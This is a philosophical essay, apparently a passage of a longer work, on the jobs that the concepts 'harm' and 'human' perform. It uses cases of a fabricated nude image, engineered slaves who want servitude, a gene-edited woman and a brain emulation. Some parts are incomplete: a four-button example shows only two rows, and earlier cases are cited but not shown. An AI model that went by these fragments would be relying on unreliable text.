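Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg later built a theory of the criminal law around this principle. Using harm to justify interference favors a narrow concept of harm. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi discuss a "scope problem": if too many things count as harms, the principle no longer protects anyone's liberty, but a very narrow definition leaves out things that plainly are harms. They try to set a suitable limit by appealing to people's needs.

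To award compensation, a court needs to know how much worse off the victim is, and compared with what. If Batman sued over the tear gas, the court would presumably compare his condition with what it would have been if the Joker had left him alone. It would hardly excuse the Joker on the grounds that he had been about to do something worse.

People who want to be careful have to compare the options they have now. The counterfactual account is a poor guide for them, as Johansson and Risberg show with an example from Erik Carlson. Batman can press any of four buttons:

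| Button | How Batman would fare | What he would have pressed otherwise | Does pressing it harm him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Slightly less well than with the first, which is very good for him | The first | Yes |
| Third | Very badly | The fourth, which is even worse | No |

If Batman has some reason to avoid harming himself, the account implies that he has a reason to press the third button rather than the second, but he obviously has no reason to prefer the third.

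Caution also concerns harms that never happen. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Beth drives drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Some philosophers hold that the risk itself harmed Adam, but the paper argues that three recent attempts to show this fail. If risk is not itself a harm, a careful driver has to consider risks as well as harms.

Each of these jobs calls for a different comparison, so the comparison could vary with the job. Alastair Norcross and Justin Klocksiem hold that whether an act counts as harmful depends on the conversation in which it is discussed. Johansson and Risberg object that this makes it hard to see how there could be moral rules against harming, because a person either performs an act or does not, whatever the conversation. This is a good objection to letting speakers set the comparison, but it has less force against a statute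 on damages that states which comparison courts should use.

### A fabricated intimate image

Suppose a man uses software to turn a woman's holiday photographs into a realistic image of her naked. In one version, he sends it to her colleagues. In another, he keeps it to himself and she never finds out.

| Job of "harm" | He sends the image | He keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying interference | Harm | Depends on the account of harm |
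| Grounding compensation | Harm | No loss to measure |
| Guiding caution | A reason not to make it | A reason not to make it, since it may leak |

Sending the image counts as a harm for all three purposes. Even if her colleagues realize that it is a fake, it humiliates her and she may lose work. The humiliation is no less harmful when nobody has used a camera, as somebody had in the familiar cases, and nobody has seen *her* body. The man might point to these differences, and they may matter to whether he has invaded her privacy.

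Preemption could arise here too. Suppose a second man was about to circulate a crueler fake of her but gave up the idea when he saw the first man's. The counterfactual account then implies that the first man did her no harm. Legislators have no reason to accept this, because they could forbid circulating either fake.

When the man keeps the image secret, the jobs of "harm" no longer lead to the same answer. A court cannot restore the woman to her earlier position, since her life has gone as it would have anyway. The man still has a reason to delete the file, as someone might steal his computer. It is harder to say whether the state may interfere under the harm principle. On Shiffrin's account, the existence of the image might count as a harm, because the woman would object to it if she knew. But she might also object to a sketch he drew from memory, or to a daydream, and few people want the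 police to deal with those.

One can also hold that the man has wronged her without harming her. Rabenberg draws this distinction using a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. A thief who took the money would have wronged the billionaire, but Rabenberg thinks an accidental loss would harm the billionaire just as much. On the view that the man has only wronged her, legislators need a reason besides harm to ban secret images, unless their reason is the risk that the images will leak.

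### Beings made to want servitude

Armstrong asks what we should do if someone genetically engineers a humanoid race of slaves who strongly want to be slaves but do not enjoy it. In the paradigm cases of slavery, people hated being slaves and wanted to be free, so their desires did not conflict with their enjoyment the way the engineered slaves' desires do.

Suppose these beings' lives also contain enough friendship and rest to be worth living. If the engineer had never made them, they would not have existed, so it is hard to say they would have been better off. This is a version of the non-identity problem, which concerns acts that determine who will exist. Gardner (2014) rejects the non-comparative account of harm but thinks a different account may still explain what is wrong with such acts. Johansson and Risberg consider a case in which someone creates a child who has a good life but dies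 of a disease soon after turning ten. They think it is unclear whether creating him harmed him, and note that philosophers have defended both answers.

Shiffrin's account surprisingly implies that the servitude of Armstrong's beings is not a harm, because it fits their will perfectly, although their lack of enjoyment might be. On the account that counts any bad state as a harm, they are badly off in both freedom and enjoyment. Rabenberg notes, however, that defenders of this account may set a different acceptable level for each person. If the acceptable level of freedom depends on how much someone values it, the engineer can lower that level by weakening the beings' desire for freedom.

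On a third kind of account, an act harms someone if it causes her to be in a state she would be better off without. Wanting work that one does not enjoy seems to be such a state. But if the engineer built each being's whole personality around this desire, perhaps that being could not have existed without it.

The three jobs now come apart:

- **Justifying interference.** Under the harm principle, a legislator who wants to ban the project has to find a victim. If the beings are not victims, she might have to cite workers whose wages would fall, which is hardly the main thing wrong with it.
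- **Grounding compensation.** Without the engineer's act these beings would not exist, so there is no earlier or alternative position to restore them to. A court could order him to give them leisure, but it could not use the ordinary measure of damages.
- **Guiding caution.** An engineer who has not yet begun can see that beings who enjoyed what they wanted would have better lives. This gives him a reason to choose another design, even though different individuals would live those lives.

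Once the beings exist, their owner has to decide whether to free them, and the problem of who would exist no longer arises. If well-being is enjoyment, keeping a slave harms her as long as she would enjoy freedom more, but if well-being is getting what one wants, freeing her might harm her. Bradley required an account of harm to be neutral between theories of well-being, so an account that meets this requirement cannot settle the case by itself.

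### What people use "human" for

Kronfeldner (2018), in *Divide and Conquer*, distinguishes three things that scientists may mean by "human nature": what makes someone a member of the group called human, a description of how members of that group typically live, and the set of factors that explain why they live that way. Kronfeldner thinks nothing can fill all three roles, as a single essence was traditionally thought to do, partly because members of every species vary. If common descent makes people human, for instance, we can use it to determine who belongs to the group but not to describe what they are like.

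Researchers disagree even about which group "human" refers to. Biologists may mean only present-day people, or they may include Neanderthals. Sociologists may mean everyone who can communicate and deal with others in rational and moral ways. Kronfeldner regards none of these uses as more scientific than the others.

Outside science, people also use "human" to mark who is owed certain treatment, and they have often used it for their own group. Philosophy Talk's *Being Human is Like Being Here* cites Native American tribes that called themselves "the human beings". Kronfeldner argues that the concept's content has varied from group to group, but that it has kept its political function of separating insiders from outsiders. She connects this with dehumanization, which Smith's *Dehumanization, Essentialism, and Moral Psychology* defines as conceiving of other human beings as subhuman. His historical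 example is Morgan Godwyn's description of how English colonists in the seventeenth century regarded enslaved Africans.

This function is a serious problem for the functional criterion. Enslaved Africans were human by descent, whatever the colonists' purposes, so the colonists were wrong to deny it. But if people kept the concept because it separated insiders from outsiders, the criterion implies that the colonists applied it correctly. A defender of the criterion has to say, as with *marriage*, that some purposes do not count, or else describe the function as marking those who are *really* owed certain treatment.

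### An edited genome and an emulated brain

Suppose a woman's parents had thousands of changes made to her genome when she was an embryo. She is immune to most viruses and can see ultraviolet light. She is human if descent determines membership of the species, because her parents are human, but enough editing could exclude her if membership depends on a cluster of typical traits. The concept "human" also explains less about her than about other people, so a doctor who knows only that she is human may be wrong about how she will react to a drug.

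None of this affects how others should treat the woman. She can suffer, make plans and keep promises as well as anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, some people believe there are moral prohibitions on altering the properties that make up human nature. If they are right, the scientists who edited the embryo did something wrong, but it does not follow that the woman has fewer rights.

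Suppose technicians scan the brain of a man called Tom and write a program that emulates it closely enough to respond as he would. The emulation has no cells, and copying a brain is not biological reproduction, so it does not belong to the human species by descent. It may well count as human in the sociologists' sense, though, because it can argue, apologize and keep a secret.

Calling the emulation "human" explains part of what it does. A psychologist could predict that stories that embarrass Tom will also embarrass the emulation, but a physiologist could predict nothing about its digestion. Whether people owe the emulation the treatment they owe Tom depends largely on whether it has experiences, and talking with it may not be enough to tell.

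"Certain treatment" also covers several things. If the emulation can feel pain, that is enough reason not to torture it. It does not follow that it should have a vote, because someone could run a thousand copies of it the day before an election. The edited woman does not raise this problem, and she should have one vote like everyone else.

### Whether naming the job restates the question

In all four cases, the answers people care about most depend on a job described in moral terms. If the job of "human" is to mark who is owed certain treatment, we have to know whether the emulation is owed that treatment before we can call it human. But that is what people wanted to know when they asked whether it was human. The same difficulty arose over taking the ventilated patient's heart.

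Joseph Raz made a similar complaint about harm, which Tahzib discusses in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*. Raz held that "causing harm" gets its specific content from a moral theory. If so, the harm principle seems redundant, because we need the theory to apply it. Feinberg's version illustrates the difficulty, since for legal purposes he counted a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also wronged her. A legislator therefore cannot use harm to find out whether the man with the secret image has wronged anybody.

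A defender can reply that the function still rules out some answers, even if it does not select one. This is true as long as part of the function can be described without moral terms. Suppose that one function of "harm" is to draw attention to what people's conduct does to others. Then the man who sent round the fake image can't excuse himself by saying that he never used a camera, because how he made the image doesn't change what it did to her.

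This description also implies that the slaves' desire for servitude does not settle whether they are harmed. If wanting a condition were enough to make it harmless, anyone could avoid harming his victims by first changing what they want, and the concept would no longer draw attention to what he had done to them. This is a good reason not to rely on Shiffrin's account alone, but the concept's function does not settle whether the engineer harmed the slaves by creating them.

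On this reply, counting as "human" for one job does not, without further argument, settle whether something counts as "human" for another. The number of edits in a woman's genome may matter to a biologist, but it is no reason to deny her a vote. The emulation's lack of human descent does not show that anyone may torture it. Its resemblance to Tom does not show that it has his rights either, since a film of Tom also resembles him.

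Some people will reject even these exclusions because they believe that only the descendants of human beings have rights, so descent does matter to how we should treat the emulation. Such a person may agree with his opponents that "human" serves to mark who is owed protection. If he does, he has not misunderstood the concept's function, and they will have to give him moral reasons for protecting the emulation.
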